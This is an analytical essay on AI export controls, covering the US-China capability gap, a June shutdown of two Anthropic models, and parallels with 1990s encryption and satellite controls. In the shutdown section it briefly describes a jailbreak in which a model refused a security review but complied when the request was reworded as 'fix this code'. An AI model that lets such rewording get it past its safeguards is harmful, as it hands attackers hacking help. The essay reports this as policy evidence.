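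CFR reports that DeepSeek chose different tests and put its model only three to six months behind. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable than DeepSeek's. Although CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, it committed to its tests before seeing the scores, and developers couldn't train their models on the unpublished ones.

Opinion about China's progress in AI has shifted faster than the evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. If the trends of that week had continued, Chinese models would have passed American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027. But in late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, and by 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the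 index.

The gap between the best American and Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the American score rose by 7 points and the Chinese one by 1. This is better evidence of a widening gap than a comparison with January, when Huxiu says the gap was only 4 points. That comparison overstates the change because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks, on which Chinese models do worse.

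The best estimate is probably a lead of four to eight months in general ability for most of 2026, and a larger lead by the end of the year.

### How much of the gap comes from the controls

None of these figures shows what the gap would be without export controls. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee, listed three reasons why Chinese companies have less computing power: the controls, the weakness of Chinese chips, and far less access to capital. The controls contribute to the weakness of Chinese chips, but the lack of capital mostly has other causes. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

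DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. This is good evidence about DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund behind it, but weaker evidence about start-ups that have to raise money from investors.

The controls may be more effective than they look, for two other reasons. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by distilling American models, whatever chips they have, and they also had access to better chips than people often assume. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's success with them is stronger evidence that the threshold in those rules was badly drawn than that chip controls in general are ineffective.

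*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that argues export controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers had to learn to do more with fewer resources. DeepSeek found cheaper ways to train and run models, but it published many of them, so American companies could use the same methods on far more chips.

Hacking tests give a hint about distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. Yet K3 was close to those models on many general tests.

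The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this pattern. American developers block many answers about hacking, so a company that copied their models would learn less about it. A possible innocent explanation is that Moonshot cared more about coding and office work.

The late widening of the gap fits the view that controls matter more as models need more chips. But it doesn't settle the question either, because American developers were also tightening their defences against distillation at the time and releasing new models unusually quickly. Controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say with confidence whether they account for one month of the gap or six.

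### What a lead of a few months is worth

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that any lead in AI will be short because competitors will soon develop models good enough to replace the leader's. The record since 2023 supports this for individual models, but by the time Chinese developers caught up with one, American developers always had a better one. Whether a short lead is useful depends on what the leader does with it.

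If American companies get six months with a model that is excellent at finding software flaws before anyone can download a comparable one, they can fix many of those flaws before most attackers can find them. Cody reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by the time of the June order. A six-month delay matters much less to an army that takes five years to adopt new equipment.

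Supporters of controls have two further replies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that critics focus too much on semiconductors, when the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead in advanced AI, which needs rapidly growing computing power. CFR adds that the lead may grow because American companies use AI to speed up their research. If so, a lead of a few months could become much larger. This is the strongest case for chip controls, but it depends on a forecast, and for most of 2026 the lead was not clearly longer than its average since 2023.

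The other reply is that test scores don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. Suppose a Chinese and an American company have equally good models, but the American one has seven times as many chips. It can run about seven times as many copies to serve customers, test ideas or look for flaws in software.

### What the June shutdown prevented

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. Critics say it prevented nothing because other models had the same abilities, but whether they are right depends on which abilities they mean.

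On the Amazon jailbreak, the critics have the better evidence. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fable refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work, so an attacker who wanted that kind of help on 13 June could have used GPT-5.5.

But GPT-5.5 was not as good at hacking as the model underneath Fable. In one AISI test, a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the test in one of ten attempts, and the earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often. Officials were therefore right that Fable's safeguards restricted access to unusual hacking ability. The shutdown would have prevented harm if someone had completely broken through those safeguards between 12 June and 1 July.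 Nobody is known to have done so before or since the order.

The opposing claim is that the pause gave defenders time, as one official had suggested in June. There are three difficulties with it.

The order deprived defenders of their best tool, Mythos, for two weeks. Mythos had been available only to organisations that used it to protect software. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Anthropic had chosen to show her the Amazon research, so her view may not be representative, but more than 120 professionals had signed a letter taking the same side.

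The pause was also so short that many defenders would have needed longer just to install patches they already had. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices such as VPN gateways.

Finally, officials haven't shown publicly how the government used the time. They may have fixed important systems without announcing it, which would be sensible. The only public security improvement is Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks a technique that gave attackers little they didn't already have.

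Chinese models have since made another such pause less likely to be useful. In July, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But the best American models succeeded six or seven times, so CEPA's prediction that Chinese systems would probably match Fable within months seems too confident when applied to hacking.

### Encryption in the 1990s

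In the 1990s, American officials generally let companies export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

Anyone who seriously wanted to hide messages from American intelligence could get strong encryption, because its mathematics was in textbooks and programmers outside the United States could write their own software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods.

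Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the export controls on encryption left much of the world's web traffic weakly protected for several years. This helped intelligence agencies but was bad for people who shopped online. The controls delayed the spread of encryption but failed to stop it.

Some of the harm appeared much later. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export keys, which programmers had never removed. One of the vulnerable websites belonged to the National Security Agency. A government that orders a company to weaken a product for foreigners may also weaken security at home.

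Like strong encryption in the 1990s, published model weights are available abroad from the start. The best closed models remain scarce for several months because, although textbooks explain how to train a model, only a few companies can afford to do it at the largest scale.

### Satellites after 1999

Satellites are a better test of the costs of export controls. American manufacturers had launched commercial satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. When some of the rockets failed, two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped the Chinese work out why. Congress worried that the advice would also improve China's missiles. In March 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons.

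American companies then lost a large part of the market. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put their average share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent afterwards. European companies gained from this. One, now part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised a satellite that it could launch from China because it contained no controlled American parts.

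Only part of that loss came from the controls. Demand for satellites also collapsed with the technology bubble in 2001, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. When the Commerce Department surveyed the American space industry, companies blamed the rules for about $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012. Those losses are serious but much smaller than the fall in market share suggests, and companies that disliked the rules had reason to exaggerate them.

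The satellite export controls largely ended American help with Chinese rockets, but they didn't stop China from improving its rockets or building satellites for other countries, such as Nigeria and Venezuela. In 2014 the US government eased the burden on sales to allies by returning most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list, but it kept the ban on sending them to China.

Lutnick's June order was similarly flawed because it treated a Canadian student and a Russian spy alike, which gave friendly customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

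### Costs to the United States

Nvidia said in May 2025 that export restrictions on its H20 chip would cost it about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, or about 15 percent of the sales it would otherwise have expected. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared American suppliers of Chinese companies restricted under earlier controls with similar firms, and found that the suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value.

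Supporters of controls reply that lost sales matter for security only if companies then spend less on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation. But the study covered years when worldwide demand for AI chips grew so fast that Nvidia could sell almost everything it made. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if demand fell and a company needed Chinese customers.

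#### Allies and other foreign customers

The June order cost little in direct sales because it did not last long. Its critics worry more about trust. CEPA argues that allied governments now know that if they build on American models, Washington can cut off their access without warning. R Street says the order gives countries a reason to develop their own AI or find other partners.

Lifting the order didn't remove this concern, because Lutnick can reimpose it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the government kept the legal powers behind the AI Diffusion Rule when it abandoned the rule in 2025. A Danish hospital choosing a model for the next five years has to consider what a later administration might do.

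Allied customers have few good alternatives to American models. A Chinese model exposes them to Beijing's export rules and may be months behind. Nobody can switch off an open model that they download and run themselves, but they would have to give up some quality, and their data centre would probably still need American chips. They are more likely to sign contracts with several suppliers and keep an open model in reserve than to leave suddenly.

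#### The American AI exports programme

The order also undercut one of the administration's own projects. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, from chips to models. Companies that join get diplomatic help, faster licence reviews and easier access to government credit. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* reports that applications were due on 30 June, so companies had to finish them while Fable was offline.

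Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said the order showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. A technology industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and security. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer thought the programme was still worth joining and that the order could be a one-off. But he thought companies would need a backup in case part of their package suddenly became unavailable.

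These predictions come from people with something to sell or defend, and none of them cited a cancelled contract. But the objection is sound even if the losses turn out to be small, because a government can't easily promise reliable access to its technology while reserving the right to withdraw it within hours.

Christopher Padilla, the former Commerce official, made a related complaint on LinkedIn. The same bureau that stopped Fable has a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. It seems odd to restrict an essay-writing service in Canada more strictly than H200 chips in Shanghai if the aim is to slow China.

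### Costs to Chinese laboratories

Chinese controls on AI have done companies little harm so far because the October draft is not in force. The ministries also seem to have written it to limit the damage, as it does not restrict foreign access. A ban on such access would have threatened most of MiniMax's business, for example. Before its stock market listing, the company reported that it earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from apps.

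Companies that install models on customers' own computers have the most to lose. A bank in Riyadh that wants a Chinese model on its premises may have to wait weeks for a Chinese licence, and could buy from a French developer in the meantime. It also has to worry that officials will refuse the next upgrade. Licensing models is only one of five sources of income Epoch identifies for Chinese AI companies, so the total loss would probably be modest.

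American chip controls seem to hurt Chinese laboratories more than China's own rules do, because a company without enough chips can't serve all the customers it could win. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores higher. Scarce and weaker chips may be part of the reason, though a model also costs more if it takes more steps to finish a task. Chinese models had long competed on price, and CAISI found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

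### Controls as bargaining power

Governments can benefit from a control even when it does little to slow a competitor. China's rare-earth controls are the clearest example. MOFCOM suspended the broadest controls before they had stopped many shipments, and got American concessions in the same deal, including a suspension of BIS's Affiliates Rule.

The June order worked similarly. It probably prevented few attacks, but within three weeks Anthropic had promised the government closer cooperation, and OpenAI had let officials vet the first customers for GPT-5.6. If the administration mainly wanted influence over how companies release models, the order quickly achieved that aim. The administration could perhaps have gained much of that influence without an export control, since Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for almost two years.

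Using export controls to bargain conflicts with using them to delay a rival. A government gets something in return for a control by relaxing it, which lets the technology start to reach the rival. When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee, it gave up part of the American lead in computing power for revenue. It can revoke the licences later, but it can't get back the chips that Nvidia has already delivered.
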